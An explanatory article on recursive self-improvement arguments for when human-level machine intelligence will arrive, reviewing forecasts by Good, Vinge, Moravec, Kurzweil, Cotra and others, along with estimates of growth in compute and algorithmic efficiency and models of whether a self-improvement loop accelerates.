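# Recursive self-improvement arguments for when human-level machine intelligence will arrive

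## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement arguments concern when machines will match people at intellectual work. They start from two trends, cheaper computing and better algorithms, and add a feedback loop. Designing AI systems is itself intellectual work, so machines that get good at it should bring still better machines sooner. People have used these arguments to forecast dates since the 1960s, and the first dates fell within the twentieth century. In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser reported that published forecasts clustered around 2040 to 2050. Some forecasts from 2026 fall before 2030.

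Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Computing power and algorithms improve exponentially.
2. At some level of computing power and algorithmic quality, machines match people at AI research.
3. Machines then do that research.
4. Each improvement yields enough further improvement to keep the loop going.
5. No other input, such as electricity, data or time for experiments, blocks the loop.
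6. So human-level machine intelligence arrives by a date that one can forecast.
7. So machines will do a given professional task, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract, by that date.

The argument depends on its first five steps. If it works, the sixth follows from them and then serves as the premise for the seventh. Someone who gives each of the first five an 80 percent chance, granting the ones before it, ends up with about 33 percent for all five (0.8 to the fifth power). That number limits how much the argument can support a date, but the date itself could be more likely, because people could build human-level machines without recursive self-improvement.

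### Where the steps come from

The idea of recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

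Much of this argument is true by definition. Step 2 follows because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at AI research, but Good does not say how much computing power or what sort of algorithm such a machine would need. His only support for step 4 is the word "unquestionably", as he goes straight from what the machine could design to what would then happen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to this inference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop hits a bottleneck. Good does not mention the possibility of a bottleneck (step 5) in the passage.

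Good's estimates of when the machine would be built cannot follow from recursive self-improvement, which starts only after someone has built the machine. Good (1962) guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". By 1965 his estimate was less specific, and he thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built within the twentieth century.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left.

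This is step 1 without the algorithms. Vinge treats software as a source of delay, a "tricky process" of false starts that would probably push the arrival past the point where hardware equals the brain. Vinge reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted that this point was ten to forty years away. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, in which case the shortfall could be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge also leaves open a doubt about steps 3 and 5. If engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex design work behind new hardware, hardware progress would level off and no runaway would occur.

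In both texts, the loop begins only once a superhuman machine exists, so it explains why progress would be fast afterwards but not when that machine would arrive. Muehlhauser (2012) likewise lists two separate claims, that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that there is a good chance an intelligence explosion follows it. One could accept either claim without the other.

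In the seven-step version, the loop starts earlier. This version assumes only that machines will match people at AI research, and that the loop will then produce everything else. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes that a system far below human level overall would be enough if it could design systems better than itself, though it was not obvious to him that any such system could exist. If one can, the loop runs before human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and makes it arrive sooner. Only in that case does self-improvement matter to a forecast of HLMI rather than of what comes after it.

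Chalmers's reconstruction is more careful than Good's or Vinge's, but much less specific about the date. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He argues that hardware trends are a poor guide because the biggest obstacle is finding the right algorithms. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

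Chalmers adds a precise version of step 4, the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 21 percent, so machines could keep improving machines without causing an intelligence explosion.

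Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect their growth to keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude after that. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that being able to build its own equal does not make a machine able to improve itself without limit. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference had already listed self-improvement as a topic for study, and fifty years of attempts to build such systems had all stalled. That record is evidence against those particular systems, but much weaker evidence about the systems of 2026, which already do part of the work of building their successors.

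### What counts as human-level

The date in step 6 depends heavily on what "human-level" means. The definition with the longest survey record is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which researchers first put to AI experts in 2016, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. They are also asked to think of feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist while every hospital still employed radiologists.

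The same surveys also define full automation of labor, which concerns occupations rather than tasks. It occurs when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

Other definitions are less demanding. In a 2014 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can carry out *most* human professions at least as well as a typical human. Muehlhauser showed how much a phrase like that leaves unspecified by filling in the details: 95 percent of the occupations in US labor statistics, the performance of the median worker, six months of training or less, and a cost of up to 10,000 times the worker's. A machine that expensive would meet this definition but would not replace any workers. For effects on the job market, Muehlhauser suggested asking about 70 percent of occupations at human cost instead.

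If human-level means every task or every occupation, machines reach it only when they can also do physical jobs, such as wiring a new house. If it means every remote job, that is, all work that a person can do entirely through a computer, machines don't need to be able to wire houses, but they do need to be able to draft contracts as a lawyer does. If it means AI research only, they don't need to be able to do either.

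Forecast dates vary with the definition of the milestone, so a date without its definition is close to useless. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a chance of 60 percent or more that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, from late 2023, the chance that machines could do every task reaches 50 percent in 2047, and the chance that they could do every occupation reaches 50 percent in 2116. Clark's forecast differs from the survey in more than its definition, because he is one person speaking two and a half years later. The gap between 2047 and 2116 is harder to explain away, because both dates come from one pool of researchers and the two milestones ought to lie close together, since occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what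 causes the gap. They suggest that it may be largely an effect of wording, or that people become more cautious after thinking through specific jobs, which the occupation question made them do first.

Whether step 7 follows from step 6 also depends on the definition. If HLMI means machines that can do every task, they will be able to read scans and draft contracts by the HLMI date at the latest, and possibly many years sooner. If it only means machines that can do AI research, it doesn't follow that they can read scans unless someone shows that the first ability brings the second. Chalmers makes the general point that an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, improves other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with it, and that the extent is a substantive question for any given ability. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve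 AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

### Self-improvement and explosion

"Recursive self-improvement" has at least three meanings. The loosest covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues note could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. The strictest requires full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human involvement, and adds that "we are not there yet". A third meaning, between these two, includes partial automation with feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, applies the term to everything from people still doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon die out.

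These differences cause confusion. Anthropic reported early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and in May 2026 Axios described them as signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's own article put recursive self-improvement in the future, but it used the strict sense of the term, so both were right by their own definitions.

The middle sense is the useful one for forecasting. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The loose sense is too weak to change any forecast date. The strict sense puts the start of the process too late, because a laboratory that has automated half its research may already be moving faster than it otherwise would.

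Such a process might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Definitions of this term also vary in strength. Cunningham and colleagues use the mathematical version, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The surveys of AI researchers ask about a milder and broader version, a feedback loop that makes technological progress in general more than ten times faster within five years. Someone can still expect the second while doubting the first, since no physical process could literally achieve infinite capabilities.

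Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish both from "R&D automatability", the point at which AI could, on its own, make technological improvements that are at least as good as those of human researchers and cost the same. Reaching that point would satisfy step 2. Step 3 could still lag, because firms might keep employing people out of habit or because the law required it. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

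### What a timeline forecast says

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually quote one or two points from it. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will have reached the milestone. If the median is 2047, half of the probability lies after that year, and some of that half may be for AI never reaching the milestone, so the forecast is not a claim that it will happen in about 2047.

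The 10 percent date is the year by which a forecast gives HLMI a one-in-ten chance of having arrived. Grace and colleagues report 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. The 10 percent date can matter more than the median to anyone who needs years to prepare. Two forecasts can also have similar 10 percent dates but very different medians. In the same survey, the 10 percent dates for every task (HLMI) and for every occupation are ten years apart, 2027 and 2037, while the medians are 69 years apart.

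Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which allows a long tail of late dates) and then averaged the curves, so the published median may not match any respondent's own forecast. They also told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The probabilities are conditional on that assumption, so a reader who expects a war or a ban on AI research to interfere would put the dates later.

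A single year also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave a personal 70 percent interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for the wait until HLMI. Quoting only the median of such a forecast would leave out most of the information in it.

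## Dates drawn from growth in computing power and algorithms

Many timeline forecasts get their date from step 1 alone, without the feedback loop. The forecaster estimates how much computation human-level ability needs, projects how much will be available each year, and reads off the year in which the available amount catches up. If it grows by a constant factor every year, the wait is:

years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

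The predicted wait depends on the logarithm of the computing requirement, so misjudging the requirement by a given factor only adds or removes a fixed number of years, while an error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally. Forecasters can therefore disagree about the requirement by a factor of thousands and still arrive at similar dates.

### Moravec's brain-sized computer

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, because the retina is well understood and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects edges or motion at each point. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,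 or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its equivalent at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec gives no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth.

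Moravec also argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, say when their "brains" cost about $1,000. His *Power and Presence* (1998) puts the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, which is below the brain estimate by a factor of one million, or about 20 doublings. Those computers cost a few thousand dollars, so a strict $1,000 limit adds another doubling or two. Computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. The table shows what each rate implies, and what happens if the brain estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000. The last row is for comparison with more recent growth rates.

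| Growth in available computing | Wait from 1997 for a factor of one million | Extra wait if the requirement is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 40 years (2037) | 20 years |
| Doubles every 18 months | 30 years (2027) | 15 years |
| Doubles every year | 20 years (2017) | 10 years |
| Grows tenfold every year | 6 years (2003) | 3 years |

Moravec's own date was the 2020s, and he expected home computers to have the necessary power "before 2030". This is later than yearly doubling implies and closest to the date in the 18-month row.

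Muehlhauser reports that in 2009 Moravec pushed his date for the $1,000 machine back to between 2029 and 2039. The hardware was available sooner, however, without the requirement that a person be able to buy it for $1,000. Muehlhauser cites a 2015 calculation by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, that computing power equal to Moravec's brain estimate already rented for about $3 an hour. No human-level machine appeared in 2015, so by this measure hardware was not enough.

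### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, is about 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023. He acknowledged that other estimates differ by orders of magnitude, but argued that such differences move the date by relatively few years. At the growth rate he assumed for 2001, a factor of 100 amounts to about six years.

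By the time of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil had halved the requirement to 10^16 and moved the $1,000 date to 2020. He expected both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Interviewed by O'Keefe (2013) for *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he said he had "consistently said 2029" for a functioning artificial brain. His publisher traces that date to his books of 1999 and 2005.

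Kurzweil allowed the years between 2020 and 2029 for developing the software. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected to get the algorithms by reverse-engineering the brain. Brain-scanning resolution was doubling about every year, and he thought it conservative to expect effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) notes that he argues understanding of the brain is growing quickly but never converts that growth into years or compares it with the hardware trend, so it is unclear why the software would be ready on time. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from training large neural networks on data rather than copying brains, so even if a machine reaches human level in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how the software would be developed.

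People often quote 2045 as though it were Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but it is his date for the Singularity, which he places well after that. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world then spends about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so it adds about 10^26 calculations per second every year.
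3. That is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
4. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity. He waits until yearly production is a billion times greater, which happens once $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, in the mid-2040s.

The argument contains no reason to set the threshold at a billion. AI Impacts asks why adding humanity's worth of computing every year would not already be profoundly disruptive, and why adding a billion times as much would be. The growth rate is also higher than Kurzweil's usual figure. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years requires roughly a fivefold increase each year, while he usually assumes a doubling each year, which he says gives a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that rate, computing would reach 10^26 in the early 2060s.

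Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on growth that itself speeds up, and he has a model in which it does. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W. Its solution is proportional to exp((k/g)·e^(gt)), an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. As evidence he cites doubling times that fell from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year in the 1990s.

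The most important assumption is that each addition to knowledge improves computers as much as the previous one did. If discoveries get harder to make, the same equations give slower growth. Later data also did not show the expected acceleration. By 2020, forecasters were extrapolating from computing prices that halved roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware takes 25 years to improve a thousandfold, rather than the ten Kurzweil expected.

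### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the computing needed to *run* something like a brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed to *train* it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas a brain's speed is a number of operations per second. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra's report estimates the year in which a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. A transformative model is a different milestone from HLMI, and someone would still have to build it once training became affordable.

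Nobody knows what such training requires, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and compared training with several biological quantities. These are the anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
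| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
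| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The horizon in the three neural-network anchors is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This is almost immediate when the task is guessing the next word, but may take years when the task is running a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

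To estimate the supply of computation, Cotra assumed that its price halves about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, and that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these rates increase the effective computation available for training about 2.5 times a year.

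The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, roughly reproduces the model's date on its own. It requires 3 × 10^34 operations for training, 300 billion times the roughly 10^23 used for GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020. At growth of 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, which gives 2049. The full calculation, using all the anchors and their weights, gave a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. It gave a probability of arrival of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

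When Cotra released the *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she described its numbers as "very much in flux". Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that she had then put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15 percent, with a median of about 2050. The update moved the 15 percent date to 2030 and the median to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the bar for "transformative". She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because that research would then produce the remaining capabilities. This added the feedback loop to a forecast that had originally left it out. She had also come to think that training on short horizons might be enough for a model that could automate most AI research.

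### Better algorithms

Hardware growth alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures these gains as the inverse of the training compute that each year's methods need to reach a fixed level of performance.

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012. They found that the newest one needed about 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has built yet.

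Later estimates are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, triples every year.
- Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5 times a year for the whole process of building a model, including what happens after pretraining.
- Ho (2026) estimates 10 times a year for the whole process.
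- Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that the rate in pretraining depends on the size of the training run, at 1.5 times a year for small runs and 2.5 times for the largest.

Some of the spread comes from what each study counts. A better method for training a model after pretraining can raise its abilities without reducing the compute that pretraining needs, so studies of the whole process should find more progress than studies of pretraining alone. That can't explain why Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 and Ho gets 10, since both cover the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, and researchers who underestimate a recent model's compute will credit too much of its ability to better algorithms. Progress may also have been faster in the later years.

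The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of performance held fixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AlexNet misled Cotra for a similar reason. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier models left far more room for improvement.

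Gundlach and colleagues' finding complicates forecasts the most, because it means that algorithmic efficiency can't be given as a single number. A new method might save little compute on a small training run and a great deal on a large one. Over five years, an efficiency gain of 1.5 times a year compounds to about 8 times, and a gain of 2.5 times a year compounds to about 98 times. Much of the larger gain is available only to developers who can afford large training runs, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute.

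### Effective compute

Forecasters combine the two trends by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. The product, called effective compute, is the computation that a fixed, older method would have needed for the same result. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010, though data after 2024 are scarce. The table shows that rate multiplied by each estimate of algorithmic progress.

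| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5× | 6–7.5× | 3.4–3.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5× | 10–12.5× | 2.7–3.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 12–15× | 2.6–2.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 14–17.5× | 2.4–2.6 |
| Ho (2026) | 10× | 40–50× | 1.8–1.9 |

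The estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of almost seven, but the waits in the last column differ by only about two years because compute is growing so fast. If growth in compute slowed, the choice of estimate would affect the wait much more.

Astral Codex Ten uses slightly different figures, 3.6 times a year for compute and 3 times for algorithms, which multiply to about 10.7. The blog compares this with the combined 3.6 times a year expected by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. Most of the error was in algorithms, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model's four main parts. Repeating the shortcut from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor at 10.7 times a year gives 11 years instead of 29, and a date of 2031.

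Forecasters who use effective compute must also estimate how much ability it produces. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. The index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and their figures imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. This is good evidence that more effective compute brings better scores, but it doesn't show which score corresponds to HLMI, so forecasters need another basis for estimating what HLMI requires.

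### Whether brains show how much training needs

Muehlhauser was inclined to place "very little weight" on such forecasts. He noted that estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and that brains don't work much like today's computers. Clever algorithms can also make up for weak hardware, and vice versa. The AI Impacts calculation he cites, which uses a different set of brain estimates, gives a range of 2027 to 2055 for when an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour. He also thought the agreement between hardware forecasts and expert opinion was less reassuring than it looked, because many of the experts had probably heard of Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates.

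The uncertainty is greater for training. A brain's speed limits how fast the finished system has to run, but it is a poor guide to how much computation training takes. Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 operations, a factor of ten trillion. Crossing that range would take about 33 years at growth of 2.5 times a year and about 13 years at 10.7 times a year. Even 13 years is too wide a span to identify a particular year.

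Astral Codex Ten defends the anchors by arguing that the extremes roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates. The blog also argues that events have ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. By early 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that models could complete tasks that take people hours, but these models were still not human-level.

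That last argument seems to conflate two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon is the length of task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's is how long a model waits for useful feedback during training. A model could learn mostly from quick feedback and still complete long tasks afterwards, in which case METR's results would be evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than expected. Cotra updated in that direction in 2022.

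A commenter on the *Draft report* offered a more modest defence, comparing the model to a climate model. Someone who thinks that data or something else is the main obstacle can raise the computing requirement, or change how fast it falls, and see how the date changes. This defence is fair, because the model turns a disagreement about dates into one about particular numbers, although it doesn't supply those numbers.

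### What keeps the growth going

Moore's law, the most famous of these exponentials, holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, the price of computation fell as that number rose. Kurzweil argued that the exponential trend in computing began before chips and had already continued through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, and a new one takes over as the old one levels off. He expected Moore's law to end in the 2010s and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

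Moravec had a similar reply to people who said that chips would soon stop shrinking. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chip features could hardly shrink below three micrometres, because of heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of the light that draws the circuits. Chips then improved faster than before, using solutions that had been in research laboratories for years. By 1996 similar warnings had returned, this time about features of 0.1 micrometres. Moravec concluded that where there is enough financial incentive, "there is a way".

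Both replies work fairly well against predictions that one particular technology will stall, but less well for AI, where cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of the growth in training compute. If training compute grows four to five times a year and the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times, as Cotra assumes, the remaining factor of three to four comes from companies spending more and training for longer.

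The computing power available to AI researchers depends on both their spending and how much computing power each dollar buys. In Moravec's own history, falling spending cancelled out exponential growth in hardware. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. Their budgets shrank as fast as hardware improved, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

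Algorithmic progress also takes money. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at the leading AI companies has grown two to three times a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3 times a year. Efficiency has tripled each year, but the effort behind it has roughly tripled too. The number of human researchers can't grow this fast for long. A company with 1,000 researchers would need a million after ten years of doubling, and 59 million after ten years of tripling. Once staff growth slows, efficiency can keep growing at the same rate only if machines do the research or each researcher achieves much more. So even the extrapolation in step 1, if carried far enough, depends on steps 3 and 4.

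Money and electricity also limit growth in compute. If the cost of a training run tripled every year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $59 trillion in ten years, which is why Cotra capped spending at a share of GDP. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute, and they note that AI companies fund most of their spending from outside investment, not revenue. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that compute scaling would likely start to slow in about four years, around 2029.

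Some slack remains before then. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs in 2024, so moving compute from experiments to a single run could make that run up to ten times larger. A company can do this only once, and it has to give up the experiments to do so. In the longer run, AI could pay for its own growth if better models bring in enough revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year.

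Progress would continue through a slowdown. Suppose spending levels off and compute grows only as fast as prices fall, by a factor of 1.3 a year. If algorithms still improve by a factor of three a year, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes about five years, compared with less than three now. If algorithmic progress also drops to a factor of 1.5 a year, as the scale findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest it might, the same gain takes about ten years. A forecast of this kind should therefore put more probability on each year of the present boom than on each year after it. It also leaves out the possibility that governments will restrict training, which could delay the date at any growth rate.

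### The forecasts in late 2026

Cotra's main assumption, that progress would keep coming from training larger models at a rate measurable in effective compute, has held up. According to Astral Codex Ten, she also came close on spending and hardware prices, and so more or less predicted the giant data centres of the following years. Moravec's economics, by contrast, look badly out of date. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to develop a single artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". But a company trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, so it can justify spending far more than one worker's wages. Moravec himself expected factories to train robots on supercomputers and copy the results, but he still based his date on the $1,000 machine.

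Cotra's median of 2050 has held up worst. Astral Codex Ten puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who think the present approach will fail. The 2050 date could still prove right, since transformative AI has not arrived, but hardly anyone would now get it from Cotra's method with current inputs. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, which also includes automated research, it gave 2030.

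Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting limits on the date. The late limit is still plausible because, if brute-force training would become affordable by some year, other routes might get there sooner but need not take longer. The model did poorly as an early limit, since it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research had criticised this as overconfident, arguing that the model treated price trends and algorithmic progress as single fixed values when both were uncertain and could change over time.

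Two other critics were partly right. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a model with many parts could depend almost entirely on one or two, and worried mainly about Moore's law. The part that proved wrong was algorithmic progress, which he had mentioned almost as an aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten reports no such method so far, but credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, that either the current approach would succeed soon or researchers would have decades to find a better one.

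Cotra has continued to revise her forecasts in the same direction. On January 14, she made a set of forecasts for 2026. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the ones on software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

Newer forecasts keep the method but base the compute requirement on the performance of existing systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the coding tasks that models can already complete. This avoids the guesswork about neurons, though someone still has to decide what task length is enough. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for a narrower milestone, an "automated coder", meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software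 engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company could reach that point well before machines can do every task, so the date is not comparable with Cotra's 2050 or with a survey date for HLMI.

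## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it dies out

Step 4 of the argument requires each improvement in AI to bring enough further improvement to keep the loop going. Better AI can do more research, which speeds the loop up. But the next improvement usually takes more research than the last one, which slows it down. Most of the mathematics in this debate is about which effect is stronger.

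### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled only how the loop speeds up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents the simplest form of his model. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and machines then take over the research behind this trend. Each doubling now makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

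In Solomonoff's original model, the cost of computing halves every four years while humans do the research. He uses c for the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. Once machines join, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to c, and c grows each year by the number of machine researchers the yearly budget buys. If that budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

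Solomonoff also derived a date from this. He guessed that a computer equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them, enough in his view to match the scientists who were advancing the field, would have cost $100 billion then and would cost $100 million in 2025. With a budget of $10 million a year from 2025, the equations reach infinity 11 years later, in about 2036. The date assumes that someone has found the software by 2025, and he thought a general theory of problem solving could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He did not expect a literal infinity, which in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought it very likely that the machine community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

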